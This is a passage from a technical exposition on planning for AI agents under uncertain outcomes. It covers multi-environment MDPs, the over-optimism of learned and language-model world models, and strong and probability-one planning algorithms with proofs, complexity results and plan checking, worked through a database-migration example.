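The formula allows the worst distribution to differ from state to state, as if an opponent chose it afresh each time. Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, criticise this assumption because it ignores what the agent learns as it acts and tends to give overly pessimistic results. Suppose a job has two steps that rely on different components, and one component, nobody knows which, has a fault that loses data 0.2% of the time. The true risk is 0.2% per job either way. An interval model with a range of 0 to 0.2% for each step has to allow for a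 fault in both components, so it gives a worst-case risk of almost 0.4% and would reject the job under a 0.3% limit that the job actually meets.

Raskin and Sankur's alternative is a *multi-environment MDP*, a short list of complete MDPs with the same states and actions, exactly one of which is true. Their example is a treatment guideline that has to work for two groups of patients who respond differently, when doctors can't tell which group a patient belongs to. The planner looks for one policy that is good enough in every environment, and the policy can base its choices on what has happened so far. For the database, one environment might have a large enough disk, where copying succeeds 90% of the time, and the other a disk that is too small, where copying always fails harmlessly. Copying until it works never succeeds in the small-disk environment, but copying twice and then calling the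 engineer succeeds in both. If the agent has many small databases to move and the first copy succeeds, it can rule out the small-disk environment for the rest. With an interval model, the agent couldn't rule anything out this way, because the ranges stay the same whatever it sees.

Raskin and Sankur show that an agent that could be in either of two environments may have policies that reach its goal with probability arbitrarily close to 1, but none that reaches it with probability 1. This cannot happen in a single MDP. For example, an agent might have to choose between two irrevocable settings, each correct in one environment, after running a harmless test that comes out positive slightly more often in one environment than in the other. By repeating the test, the agent can make its chance of choosing wrongly as small as it likes, but never zero.

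Computing such a policy becomes harder as the number of environments grows. With two environments, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a probability-one policy exists. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) proves that the problem is PSPACE-complete for an arbitrary number of environments, so every known exact method can take exponential time. A successful policy may also need memory exponential in the number of environments. Raskin and Sankur show that if the required probability is below one, the problem is NP-hard even with two environments.

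Intervals and lists of environments protect against wrong probabilities, but they cover an outcome missing from the original model only if the modeller gave it a range starting at zero or included it in one of the environments.

### Learned world models

A *learned world model* is usually a neural network trained on recorded experience to predict what will happen after an action. A robot might use such a model to predict the results of several movements before choosing one.

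These models tend to predict success too often. *MiraBench* (2026), a test of robot world models, describes an episode in which the real robot fails to lift a milk carton but the predicted video shows a clean lift. The likely reason is that the training data contained mostly successes. To measure the effect, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, altered movements that had succeeded, for instance by loosening the grip or releasing the object too early, and ran the altered versions in a simulator to see which failed. On one set of tasks, a publicly released model rated 79% of 484 such failures as more like successes than failures.

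Additional training on altered movements with verified results lowered the figure to between 30% and 43% in four separate runs. In the most closely examined run, however, the model misclassified 38% of real successes as failures, compared with 31% for a model with ordinary extra training. On another set of tasks, the released model rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also rated 99.7% of successes as failures. A model that predicts failure for every action misses no failures, but it can't help an agent choose. Both error rates therefore matter, though neither shows that the model is calibrated.

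*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) shows a fine-tuned robot model that predicts missed grasps and awkward arm positions after small changes in the movement, which is some evidence that learned models can represent failure. It is harder to show whether they predict failures as often as failures happen, and plausible-looking videos are not enough to establish this.

Average accuracy is a particularly poor test for safety. A model in which overwriting always succeeds is right 99.9% of the time but omits the failures, which are what matter for safety. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) demonstrates the problem with a board game. A language model wrote the game's rules as a program, working from a description that left out one rule. The program counted as verified once it matched the true rules on a sample of randomly played games. The missing rule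 decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A program without the rule could pass with 100% accuracy, yet a player who planned with that program won 40.4% of games, against 49.5% for one who planned with the true rules.

Random testing missed the rule because random players rarely reach the positions where it applies, whereas a planner trying to win seeks them out. Even without a rare rule, a planner can favour actions whose risk has been underestimated. Suppose there are ten methods of moving a database, each with a true loss rate of 0.2% and 500 logged attempts. Each method has a 37% chance of showing no losses in its log, so there is a 99% chance that at least one of the ten shows none, and a planner that minimises estimated risk will choose it.

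In a second paper, *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026), Aguilar Martín used a simulated cart with a small reward to its left and a larger one to its right, behind a wall that the model omitted. In every episode the planner drove the cart into the wall and left it there. Only about 2% of the situations for which the planner queried the model fell in the region where the random test could provably detect an error. These papers are preprints by a single author, and their games and simulations were designed to expose the gap, so they show that the gap can be severe but not how common it is. They also report a remedy in a game with hidden information, where replacing one of 2,000 random test games with one played by a competent player exposed an error that the random tests had missed.

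### Language models as predictors and authors

Language models can predict the result of an action from a written description. *From Word to World* (2025) tested this in several text environments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted 57% of next states correctly in a simulated science laboratory, and 73% after seeing three examples. Smaller models trained on recorded transitions reached 98% to 99% in the laboratory and in a simulated household. When predicting the responses of software tools, they reached only 49% on F1, a score that penalises both wrong and missing content. Newer models may do better than these results from late 2025. If errors are independent, a model that is 98% accurate at each step has only a 36% chance of predicting fifty steps in a row correctly.

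Predictions of this quality can still improve an agent's choices. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), an agent that chose actions by their predicted consequences reached 66.4%, compared with 70.4% when it could see the true consequences and 56.9% when it took the majority vote of its own suggestions. This is good evidence that a model can help on average, but a safety limit depends on the cases that an average hides.

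Other people's actions are one source of such cases. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) compared how plans for multiplayer games did inside a language model and in the real game engine. When the model did not know the other players' moves, the plans looked more successful in the model than they were in the engine. Information missing from the prompt can have the same effect. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) notes that a fixed prompt may leave out facts that determine an action's result. Free disk space is such a fact when copying a database.

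The form of the prediction also matters. The model in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) considers several possible user replies but outputs only one likely next state, and an all-outcomes planner needs the replies that the model discarded. *MLE-World* (2026) comes closer to what a chance constraint needs. It uses a language model to predict how a machine-learning program will end, and converts the model's token probabilities (the weights it gives to each possible next word) into a distribution over a list of error types and a clean finish. The distribution assigns no probability to endings outside the list, and someone still has to run programs to check whether an ending given 5% happens 5% of the time.

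Counting a language model's own answers does not solve this. *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-Generated Procedural Knowledge for Virtual Laboratory Planning* (2026) tabulates transitions generated by a language model, with counts and plausibility scores. The table is easy to inspect and useful for finding candidate rules, but its frequencies measure how often the model mentions an outcome, not how often the outcome occurs. If the model never mentions the verification bug, further sampling will not add it to the table.

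Language models can also write the action descriptions that a planner uses. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) tested twenty models on PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, and found that some could write a planning domain's missing actions. In *SPAR* (2025), a system for drones, a language model writes the actions from plain-language descriptions that may omit some preconditions and effects. The model must fill these gaps from its general knowledge, and a classical planner, which allows only one result per action, then plans as if the model's action descriptions were correct.

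For an agent that works through software tools, each tool's description is part of the world model, and that description may itself be wrong. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) studies tools offered through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting language models to other programs. One of its examples is a tool described as searching local files by name, which could also change the folder's permissions so that anyone could read and alter its contents. An agent that relied on the description would not include this outcome in its world model.

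Automatic checks of the tools' code also miss destructive tools. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) reports an audit in which two people listed 1,519 tools in 40 software repositories and identified 319 as destructive. The automatic extractor that the study used for its larger sample flagged only 54 of the 319. It found another 134 but did not flag them as destructive, and it did not find the remaining 131 at all. An operator who relied on its flags alone would have missed about five in six of the destructive tools.

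## Looking for a plan that works under every outcome

Once a designer has listed the possible outcomes of every action, a computer can either find a plan that works under every outcome or prove that no such plan exists in the model. The standard method, called strong planning, dates to 1998 work by Cimatti and colleagues and searches backwards from the goal.

### The algorithm

The method builds a set *C* of *covered* states, from which the agent can reach the goal whatever happens. As before, *B* is the set of harmful states and γ(*s*, *a*) is the outcome set of action *a* in state *s*. The steps below follow the pseudocode in *Strong Probabilistic Planning* (Pereira, de Barros and Cozman), with one added rule that keeps harmful states out of *C*.

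1. Put every goal state that is not in *B* into *C*.
2. If the start state is in *C*, stop. The actions recorded so far are the plan.
3. Find every state *s* outside both *C* and *B* that has an action *a* whose outcome set γ(*s*, *a*) is not empty and lies entirely in *C*. Record *a* as the action for *s*.
4. If there are no such states, stop with the answer "no plan". Otherwise add them all to *C* and go back to step 2.

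An action with 99 outcomes inside *C* and one outside fails the test in step 3. Since harmful states never enter *C*, an action that could lead to one always fails.

### Running it on the database

In the invented database example, the goal is "moved" and the only harmful state is "lost", so *C* begins as {moved}. The algorithm then tests the three methods available at the start:

| Method | Outcome set | Outcome outside *C* |
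|---|---|---|
| Overwrite in place | moved; lost | lost |
| Copy and verify | moved; start | start |
| Engineer moves it by hand | moved | none |

Only the move by hand qualifies, so the algorithm records it for the start state, adds that state to *C* and stops with the plan "at the start, call the engineer".

If no engineer is available, the algorithm again starts with *C* = {moved}, but each remaining method has an outcome outside *C*. It can't add anything to *C*, so it stops with "no plan".

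Excluding "lost" made no difference here, because no action leads from "lost" to the goal, so the algorithm would never have covered it. The exclusion matters when the agent can pass through a harmful state and still finish the job. Suppose the agent has a fourth method. It uploads the data through a public link, which always leads to a state "exposed", and then closes the link, which always leads to "moved". With no engineer and no exclusion, the algorithm covers "exposed" in the first round and the start in the second, and returns the plan "upload, then close the link". That plan reaches the goal under every outcome, but strangers can read the customer's data until the agent closes the link. If the designer puts "exposed" in *B*, the algorithm again returns "no plan".

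### Why the answers are correct

Suppose the rounds of the algorithm are numbered, with the goal states in round 0. If a state joins *C* in round *k*, every outcome of its recorded action joined in an earlier round. Each step of the plan lowers the round number by at least one, so the agent reaches the goal in at most *k* steps. It never enters a harmful state on the way, because all the states it visits are in *C*. The algorithm is therefore sound, meaning that any plan it returns is guaranteed, in the model, to reach the goal without entering a harmful state. Nebel and Mattmüller (2013), in *AI Planning*, call the round number the backward distance of a state. A plan exists exactly when the start state has a finite backward distance.

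The algorithm is also complete, meaning that it finds a plan whenever there is one. Suppose it stops without covering the start. Then every action in every uncovered, harmless state has at least one outcome outside *C*, since otherwise the algorithm would have added that state. Whatever the agent does, these outcomes can lead it into a harmful state or keep it in uncovered states forever, so no plan guarantees that it reaches the goal safely.

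That argument doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so it also rules out policies with memory. Without the engineer, adding a count of failed copies to the state doesn't help, because the last permitted copy can fail like the others.

The round numbers also limit the plan's length. Each round adds at least one state, so in a model with *n* states the plan takes at most *n* − 1 steps. Because the algorithm adds every qualifying state in each round, its plan also has the fewest possible steps in the worst case, as Jensen and Veloso note.

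Minimizing the number of steps in the worst case may be a poor way to choose a plan. Copying up to twice before calling the engineer also works under every outcome and is much faster on average. But even if the state includes the number of failed copies, the algorithm assigns calling the engineer to the start state in its first round, so it never finds the plan that is faster on average.

Pereira and colleagues correct part of this. In their six-state example, a planner that uses only averages picks an action that reaches the goal in one step 90% of the time and never reaches it the other 10%. Strong planning avoids that action but leaves six plans, each with a worst case of four steps. One can finish in two steps, and another always takes four. Their method uses the probabilities to choose among the six. However, it considers only plans with the shortest worst case, so it would still call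 the engineer for the database.

### Reading "no plan"

The answer "no plan" is a proof that, in the model, no policy built from the listed actions can meet the guarantee if all the listed outcomes are possible. A plan may still exist in reality if the designer listed an outcome that can't happen or left out a method the agent could use.

The uncovered states also show why no plan works under every outcome. From the start state, an operator can choose an action, follow it to an outcome outside *C*, and repeat. In a finite model, this trail must end at a harmful state, a state with no available action, or a state already visited. For overwriting, it ends at "lost", so the operator must find another method or accept some risk. For copying, it returns to the start, which suggests that a plan with unlimited retries might reach the goal with probability one.

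Jensen and Veloso describe a planning problem for a power plant whose reactor has four heat exchangers and four turbines and needs at least one of each to carry its energy away. The task is to bring the plant from a bad state, such as one with a leaking heat exchanger that nobody has closed off, to a good one. A single round of control actions would be enough if nothing else broke, but the model allows any number of units to fail at any time. All four heat exchangers can therefore fail at once, which makes the reactor overheat, so no plan works under every outcome.

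The fallback is an "optimistic" plan, which needs only one outcome of each action to lead towards the goal and guarantees nothing. A designer could instead assume fewer failures, for example that at least two heat exchangers and two turbines work at the beginning and that at most one more unit fails during the recovery. The operators can then set the controls correctly for the units that have already failed and, if another fails meanwhile, shut it off in a second step. This plan is guaranteed to work in the worst case under those assumptions, but not if two more units fail.

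### How long the search takes

The search is fast when the model lists every state and outcome. A program can store, for each action in each state, the number of outcomes that are not yet in *C*. Whenever a state joins *C*, the program subtracts one from the number for every action that can lead there, and when a number reaches zero, that action's state joins *C* too. The program handles each listed outcome once, so its running time is proportional to the number of states plus the number of listed transitions, as Baral, Eiter and Zhao confirm in *Using SAT and Logic Programming to Design Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Planning*. A model with a million states and ten million transitions is easy for an ordinary computer.

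But few people write models as lists of states. They describe a situation by a set of facts, as with the office robot, and forty yes-or-no facts already allow about 1.1 trillion states. Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, shows that deciding whether a plan exists is EXP-complete for such compact descriptions. Exponential time is enough, because a program can write out all the states and then run the fast algorithm on them. Every correct planner will also need exponential time on some problems.

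These results assume that the agent always knows which state it is in. If it doesn't, the planner has to work with sets of states that the agent might be in, and the problem becomes 2-EXP-complete, another exponential jump in complexity. Five yes-or-no facts allow 32 states but more than four billion sets of states. The verification bug from the previous section causes this uncertainty, because an agent that accepts a damaged copy can't tell that state from "moved".

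A planner that takes exponential time in the worst case may solve typical problems faster. The planner MBP, which Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues used for their 2003 experiments, stores a whole set of states as a *binary decision diagram* instead of listing them one by one. The diagram is a graph of yes-or-no questions that a program follows to find out whether a state belongs to the set. The answer to a single question, such as "is the disk large enough?", can describe half of all states. Jensen and Veloso explain that the size of a diagram depends heavily on the order of the questions. Suppose the facts about a state come in pairs, and the set contains every state in which both facts of at least one pair are true. The diagram grows in proportion to the number of pairs if the questions about each pair are consecutive, but exponentially if the questions about the first fact of every pair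 come before any about the second facts.

In the 2003 paper, Cimatti and colleagues report that MBP compared well with the leading planners of its time in speed and in the kinds of problem it could express. Jensen and Veloso compared MBP with their own planner, UMOP, on a problem in which an agent walks along a beam and must start again from the beginning if it falls. The beams had from 4 to 4,096 positions, or up to about 8,000 states. MBP ran on a 266 MHz computer with 96 MB of memory and UMOP on a 450 MHz machine with 1 GB, and after allowing for this difference the two performed similarly. The beam problem has no all-outcomes plan, since the agent can fall every time, so these timings measure the search for retry plans. On a small transport problem for strong planning, UMOP took less than 0.05 seconds, and MBP's results were similar.

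*PRP Rebooted* (2023) introduced PR2, a newer planner that repeatedly solves a simplified version of the problem in which the agent can choose the outcomes of its actions, then combines the solutions into a plan. PR2 outperformed four leading planners in 17 of 18 groups of test problems. FOND-SAT, another newer planner, turns the question of whether a plan of at most a given size exists into a logic problem and passes it to a general-purpose solver.

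*FONDANT* returns to the backward search but stores only the smallest sets of facts that guarantee success. If the agent can reach the goal whenever the new server is running and has enough space, it can still do so when other facts are also true, so one entry covers all those states. This works because actions in *FONDANT*'s format may require facts to be true but never to be false.

The FONDANT paper compares the three planners on 222 problems from eight groups, with a limit of 30 minutes and 16 GB of memory per problem. An all-outcomes plan exists for 213 of these problems and not for the other nine.

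| Planner | Plans found (of 213) | The nine problems without a plan |
|---|---|---|
| FONDANT | 213 | proved that there is no plan, in under 4 seconds each |
| PR2 | 204 | ran out of time on four; for five, ruled out only plans within a limit on their form |
| FOND-SAT | 162 | ran out of time on all nine |

FONDANT needed at most 12.2 seconds for any of the 213 problems. PR2 was often faster on small problems, but on the hardest group it averaged about 130 seconds for the problems it solved, compared with 0.8 seconds for FONDANT. These are the developers' own tests, on puzzles about lifts, flat tyres and doors, so they are weak evidence about how large a model of a company's servers a planner could handle. A planner that runs out of time has not shown that no plan exists. PR2 and FOND-SAT had half an hour for each of the nine problems and did not determine whether any of them had a plan.

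### What a checker should ask for

Someone who must approve a plan needs the outcome sets, the list of excluded states and the plan itself, preferably with its round numbers. With these, they can check the plan without trusting the planner or repeating its search.

With these, the checker can confirm that the plan has an entry for the start state and excludes every state on the list. For each entry, it then looks up the action's outcomes and confirms that each is either a goal state or a state whose entry has a lower round number. If every entry passes, the agent must reach the goal, because the round number can't fall forever. The database plan has one entry, "at the start, call the engineer", and one outcome to look up. FONDANT's plans allow a similar check on whole groups of states, because each instruction consists of some facts, an action and a rank that has to fall with every outcome.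 Some planners include their own checker. For example, *MBP*, by Bertoli, Cimatti and colleagues, describes a function that validates plans. A separate program is safer, since a mistake in the planner's reading of the model could affect its validation too.

A claim that no plan exists is just as easy to check if the planner outputs the set *C*. The checker confirms that *C* contains all the permitted goal states but not the start, and that every action in every permitted state outside *C* has at least one outcome outside *C*. A planner that has merely run out of time can't supply such a set.

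None of these checks can reveal a missing outcome, so the checker should read the outcome sets first and ask who removed what. In one group of problems in the FONDANT tests, a driver has to change flat tyres, and the original description allows a tyre change to fail. The researchers deleted that outcome for all three planners, apparently as earlier work had done, because most problems in the group have no all-outcomes plan if it stays. This is reasonable for comparing speed, but the resulting plans are guaranteed to work only if every tyre change succeeds.

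## Reaching the goal with probability one by retrying

When strong planning finds no plan, as with the database without an engineer, a plan that retries may still reach the goal with probability one. Traverso's 1999 paper on strong-cyclic planning gives the example of a robot that keeps trying to pick up a block until it succeeds.

### When retrying is certain to succeed

*Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues, 2021) defines a strong-cyclic plan as a policy that can still reach the goal from every state it may lead the agent into. For any *finite-memory* policy, this condition is equivalent to reaching the goal with probability one. A finite-memory policy bases its choices on the current state and a limited amount of stored information, such as a count of failed copies that stops at two.

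In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, a finite-memory policy reaches the goal with probability 1 if and only if, from every state it can enter, some path that follows the policy leads to the goal. To prove this, we include the policy's memory in the state, so that the policy chooses its actions from the state alone. Let *n* be the number of states after this change.

Suppose the policy can take the agent to a state from which no path leads to the goal. The path to that state has finitely many steps, each with positive probability, so the agent follows it with some probability ε > 0. It then never reaches the goal, so the policy succeeds with probability at most 1 − ε.

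Now suppose that a path leads to the goal from every state the policy can enter. A shortest path from any of these states never repeats a state, so it has fewer than *n* steps, and its probability is a product of finitely many positive numbers. Let *m* be the smallest of these products, which is positive because there are finitely many states. Wherever the agent is, it has a chance of at least *m* of reaching the goal within the next *n* steps. The chance that it has not reached the goal after *n* steps is therefore at most 1 − *m*, after 2*n* steps at most (1 − *m*)², and after *kn* steps at most (1 − *m*)ᵏ. This approaches zero as *k* grows, so the agent reaches the goal with probability 1.

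By the same argument, the average time is finite, because the agent needs on average at most 1 + (1 − *m*) + (1 − *m*)² + … = 1/*m* blocks of *n* steps. For copying the database, a block is a single attempt and *m* is 0.9, so the agent needs 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 attempts on average, which gives the 3.3 hours in the earlier comparison of policies.

### Why the exact probabilities do not matter

The probability-one guarantee depends only on the sets of possible outcomes, because the proof assumes only that each listed outcome has a probability above zero. If copying succeeded 50% of the time instead of 90%, the policy would take longer on average but would still succeed with probability one.

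Aminof and colleagues present this as a known result. They cite Vardi and Wolper (1986) for the point that the exact probabilities don't matter, and Rintanen (2004) and Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2016) for the link to trial-and-error planning. Their own version of the theorem replaces chance with *fairness*. A path is fair if, whenever the agent takes the same action in the same state infinitely often, each outcome of that action also happens infinitely often. They prove that a finite-memory policy reaches the goal on every fair path if and only if it reaches the goal with probability 1.

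Half of their proof is immediate. The fair paths together have probability 1, so if all of them reach the goal, the agent reaches it with probability 1. For the other half, suppose that some fair path never reaches the goal. In a finite model, that path must end up circulating through a group of states that the policy can't leave, none of which is a goal state. The agent has a positive chance of entering that group, so its chance of reaching the goal is below 1.

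The equivalence holds for reaching a state but can fail for goals about the order of events. Suppose the operator wants two successful test copies in a row. If successes and failures strictly alternated, both would happen infinitely often, so the path would be fair, but two successes would never occur in a row. If each copy instead succeeds or fails independently at random, two successes in a row will occur with probability 1. Aminof and colleagues use a three-state model with this structure to show that several published planning algorithms, which their designers had presented as correct under fairness, are correct only when outcomes are random.

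The probabilities may also change from one attempt to the next. In *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs*, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for robust MDPs, in which an opponent picks the probabilities again at every step. If a policy has at least some fixed chance *m* > 0 of reaching the goal from every state, whatever the opponent picks, the policy reaches the goal with probability 1. Copying would therefore pass even if its success rate varied unpredictably between 50% and 95%.

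In many real tasks, only some failures happen by chance. A connection that drops once will probably not drop every time, but a revoked password will be refused however often the agent enters it. Rodriguez and colleagues' planner lets the designer state which actions are fair and which might fail forever. It also accepts conditional assumptions, such as that deleting leftover files eventually frees enough disk space, provided that the agent doesn't keep making failed copies that fill the disk again. Under this assumption, the planner can't rely on a plan that alternates between copying and deleting forever.

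### The algorithm

The algorithm for probability-one plans starts from all the harmless states and discards some, whereas strong planning starts from the goal and adds states. As before, *G* is the set of goal states and *B* is the set of harmful states. *K* is the set of states the algorithm has kept.

1. Put every state that is not in *B* into *K*.
2. In each state in *K*, delete every action that has an outcome outside *K*.
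3. Mark every state in *K* from which some path of the remaining actions leads to *G*. Goal states count as marked.
4. If every state in *K* is marked, stop. Otherwise, discard the unmarked states from *K* and go back to step 2.

If the start state is still in *K* at the end, a probability-one plan exists. In each state the plan takes an action with at least one outcome closer to the goal, measured in steps along the shortest path. All outcomes stay in *K*, and every state in *K* has a path to the goal, so the theorem applies. The plan also avoids harm under every outcome, because step 2 removes any action that could cause it.

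The algorithm never discards a state from which a probability-one policy exists. Let *W* be the set of these states. From a state in *W*, the first action of a successful policy can lead only to states in *W*, because otherwise the policy would have a positive chance of failing. As long as *K* contains all of *W*, step 2 keeps these actions and step 3 finds a path to the goal from each state in *W*, so step 4 discards no state in *W*. This argument covers policies with any amount of memory, so if a probability-one policy exists, there is also one that chooses actions from the current state alone.

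For the database, *K* starts as {start, moved}. Overwriting can lead to "lost", so step 2 deletes that action. Copying and calling the engineer remain, and both can lead to "moved", so step 3 marks the start and the algorithm stops. Without the engineer, copying is still enough for step 3 to mark the start, unless the disk is too small and the model reflects this. In that case, copying can only lead back to "start", so the algorithm finds no path to the goal and correctly reports that no plan exists.

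The database needs only one round, but an example from Asadi and colleagues shows why the algorithm must repeat its steps. In each of three states in a row, the agent can take a gamble that either reaches the goal or moves it one state closer to a trap. In the first two states it can also wait. Every state except the trap has a path to the goal, so the first round discards only the trap. The gamble in the third state might lead to the trap, so the next round discards the third state, and later rounds discard the second and then the first for the same reason.

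In this example, each gamble finishes the job about half the time, and the opponent can shift that probability by up to 0.14. An agent that starts in the first state and always gambles finishes with probability at least 73%. The algorithm answers "no" for this state, as it does for a state from which the agent can never finish.

To check a finished plan, a person needs each state's distance to the goal. For each state the plan covers, they confirm that every outcome of the chosen action is a goal state or a state the plan covers, and that at least one outcome has a smaller distance. For an all-outcomes plan, every outcome must have a smaller distance.

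Each round discards at least one of the *n* states, so a simple program needs at most *n* rounds, each of which checks all *t* transitions. *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems* (Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues, 2018) gives the best bound known at the time as proportional to *t* × *n*^(2/3), whereas strong planning needs time proportional only to *t*. *Near-Linear Time Algorithms for Streett Objectives in Graphs and MDPs* (Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues, 2019) almost closed this gap with a randomised algorithm whose expected time is proportional to *t* times a power of the logarithm of *n*. For models of moderate size, that power of the logarithm may be no smaller than *n*^(2/3).

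Models with thousands of states are easy to solve in practice. Asadi and colleagues ran a Python version of their algorithm on 432 problems with up to 10,000 states, on a machine with 8 GB of memory, and it solved 426 of them within a minute each. An earlier method, which calculates long-run averages, solved 81 of the 288 problems it applies to.

When the model is described compactly by facts, deciding whether a plan exists that reaches the goal with probability one is EXPTIME-complete, as is strong planning. Settling for probability one because no plan succeeds under every outcome therefore does not make the computation easier in the worst case.

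### What a retry plan gives up

A plan that retries without limit has no latest finishing time, unlike an all-outcomes plan. The copying agent has a nonzero chance of missing any given deadline, and the outcome sets alone do not determine how large that chance is.

They also don't distinguish a good method from a nearly useless one. Suppose a copy succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts. Its outcome set is still {moved, start}, so the algorithm accepts it. The agent then needs 1,000 attempts on average, or 125 days at three hours each, and has a 5% chance of not finishing within a year.

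This gets worse on long tasks that must start again after each failure. On the longest beam in Jensen and Veloso's tests, an agent that falls on 1% of its steps (a rate invented for illustration) needs more than 10¹⁹ steps on average to get across, even though the plan "keep walking" succeeds with probability one.

The promise also depends on each retry having a real chance of success. Suppose that one new server in a hundred has a disk that is too small, and that copying succeeds 90% of the time on the others. The chance that the disk is too small rises from 1% to 9% after one failed copy, 50% after two, and 91% after three. Calling the engineer after two failed copies solves this problem, as before. An operator with no engineer can limit the number of retries and have the agent stop and report the failure. This plan doesn't guarantee that the database will be moved, but it does guarantee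 that within a fixed time the database is either moved or unharmed.

### Success chances that shrink

The theorem assumes finitely many states, which rules out a success chance that keeps falling towards zero. Suppose that attempt number *k* succeeds with probability 1/(*k* + 1)², so that the first succeeds a quarter of the time, the second a ninth and the third a sixteenth. This could happen if each failed attempt left files behind that slowed down the next one. *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (2024) gives the general rule that the probability of a loop never ending is the product of the failure probabilities of all its rounds. Here the probability that the first *N* attempts all fail is

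(1 − 1/2²) × (1 − 1/3²) × … × (1 − 1/(*N* + 1)²) = (*N* + 2) / (2(*N* + 1)).

Each factor 1 − 1/(*k* + 1)² equals *k*(*k* + 2)/(*k* + 1)², so most terms in the product cancel. The probability that every attempt fails is 62.5% after three attempts and approaches 50% as *N* grows. The agent therefore has a 50% chance of never reaching the goal, even though each attempt has a positive probability of success.

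A correct model of this agent must include the number of attempts in the state, so it has infinitely many states. The goal is reachable from each of them, but the smallest success chance *m* in the proof no longer exists, because the chances get arbitrarily close to zero. A model that leaves out the number of attempts has only the states "start" and "moved", and the algorithm wrongly accepts the plan.

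The agent's own policy can also cause the problem. Suppose the agent can call an engineer who always succeeds, but it calls with probability 1/(*k* + 1)² on day *k* and otherwise waits. The MDP is finite and the engineer is always available, but the agent never calls in half of all runs. This policy must count days without limit, which takes infinite memory. This is why the theorem covers only finite-memory policies.

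Researchers who prove that randomised programs finish use similar conditions. *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination* (2024) states that a program finishes with probability 1 if it has at least a fixed positive chance of finishing from every state it can reach. In *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination* (2017), McIver, Morgan and colleagues note that, when there are infinitely many states, one standard rule requires the chance of progress to stay above a fixed positive number.

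That condition is sufficient but not necessary. If attempt *k* succeeds with probability 1/(*k* + 1), the chance that the first *N* attempts all fail is 1/(*N* + 1), which approaches zero. Whether retrying reaches the goal with probability one depends on whether the success chances add up to infinity. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … does, but 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … adds up to only about 0.64.

With success chances of 1/(*k* + 1), the agent succeeds with probability 1, but its average number of attempts is infinite. McIver and colleagues describe the same effect in a random walk that moves up or down by one with equal probability until it reaches zero. A company's backlog could behave like this if, each hour, the company were equally likely to finish one job or receive one more. Starting from a single job, the backlog empties with probability 1, but there is an 8% chance that it hasn't emptied after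 100 hours and a 0.8% chance after 10,000 hours. These chances fall so slowly that the average wait is infinite. The proof of the theorem shows that the average is always finite in a finite model.

### Proper policies and the fastest plan

Operations researchers study the same condition in *stochastic shortest-path problems*, which are MDPs where every step has a cost and the agent tries to reach the goal at the lowest expected total cost. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) follows Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis in calling a policy *proper* if it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state. *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (2022) instead defines a proper policy as one that has a positive chance of reaching the goal within some fixed number of steps from every state. In a finite model the two definitions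 are equivalent, by the same proof as above.

A proper policy must succeed from every state in the model, whereas a strong-cyclic plan must succeed only from the states it can enter. The database model therefore has no proper policy, because no action leads out of "lost". If the designer first runs the algorithm and keeps only the states in *K* and the remaining actions, the policy of copying until it works is proper.

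The standard theory assumes that at least one proper policy exists and that every other policy has an infinite average cost from at least one state. The second assumption fails if waiting is free, and the lowest-cost policy may then be to wait forever. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path* (2020) describes how to fix this by adding a small positive cost to every step, so that any policy that might never finish has an infinite average cost from some state.

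A planner can distinguish good retry plans from bad ones if it has probabilities and costs. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, copying until it works takes 3/*p* hours on average. Calling the engineer, who needs 20 hours, is faster on average if *p* is below 15%. A planner that minimises the average time would therefore reject the copy that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, but it needs an estimate of *p* to do so.

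*Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Bertsekas, 2017) makes the definition stricter for problems with infinitely many states by requiring a finite average number of steps to the goal. The random walk doesn't meet this requirement because it reaches zero with probability 1 but takes infinitely many steps on average.

### When the agent cannot see the state

So far the agent has always known which state it is in. In a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, it receives signals that may leave several states possible, as when the verification bug makes a damaged copy look like a good one.

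An algorithm can still answer the probability-one question. As in strong planning, the planner works with sets of states the agent might be in, and here it builds a new MDP from them. It doesn't need to know how likely each state in a set is, because only the possible outcomes matter. The new MDP is finite, though it may be enormous. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009) reports that the question can be solved in exponential time, and Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies report that it is EXPTIME-complete.

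By contrast, no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether some policy reaches the goal with at least, say, 99% probability. The answer depends on how likely each possible state is, and these probabilities can take infinitely many values as the agent collects signals. The problem remains undecidable even if an approximate answer is enough. Whether the agent can reach the goal with probability arbitrarily close to one is also undecidable (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025, *Revealing POMDPs*).

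Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies reduce the computation needed to answer the probability-one question by considering only policies that use the current observation and at most a small amount of memory. Deciding whether a policy that uses only the current observation exists is NP-complete, and they pass the problem to a general-purpose logic solver. Their program solved large models that the set-based method could not, but if it finds no policy, one with more memory may still exist.

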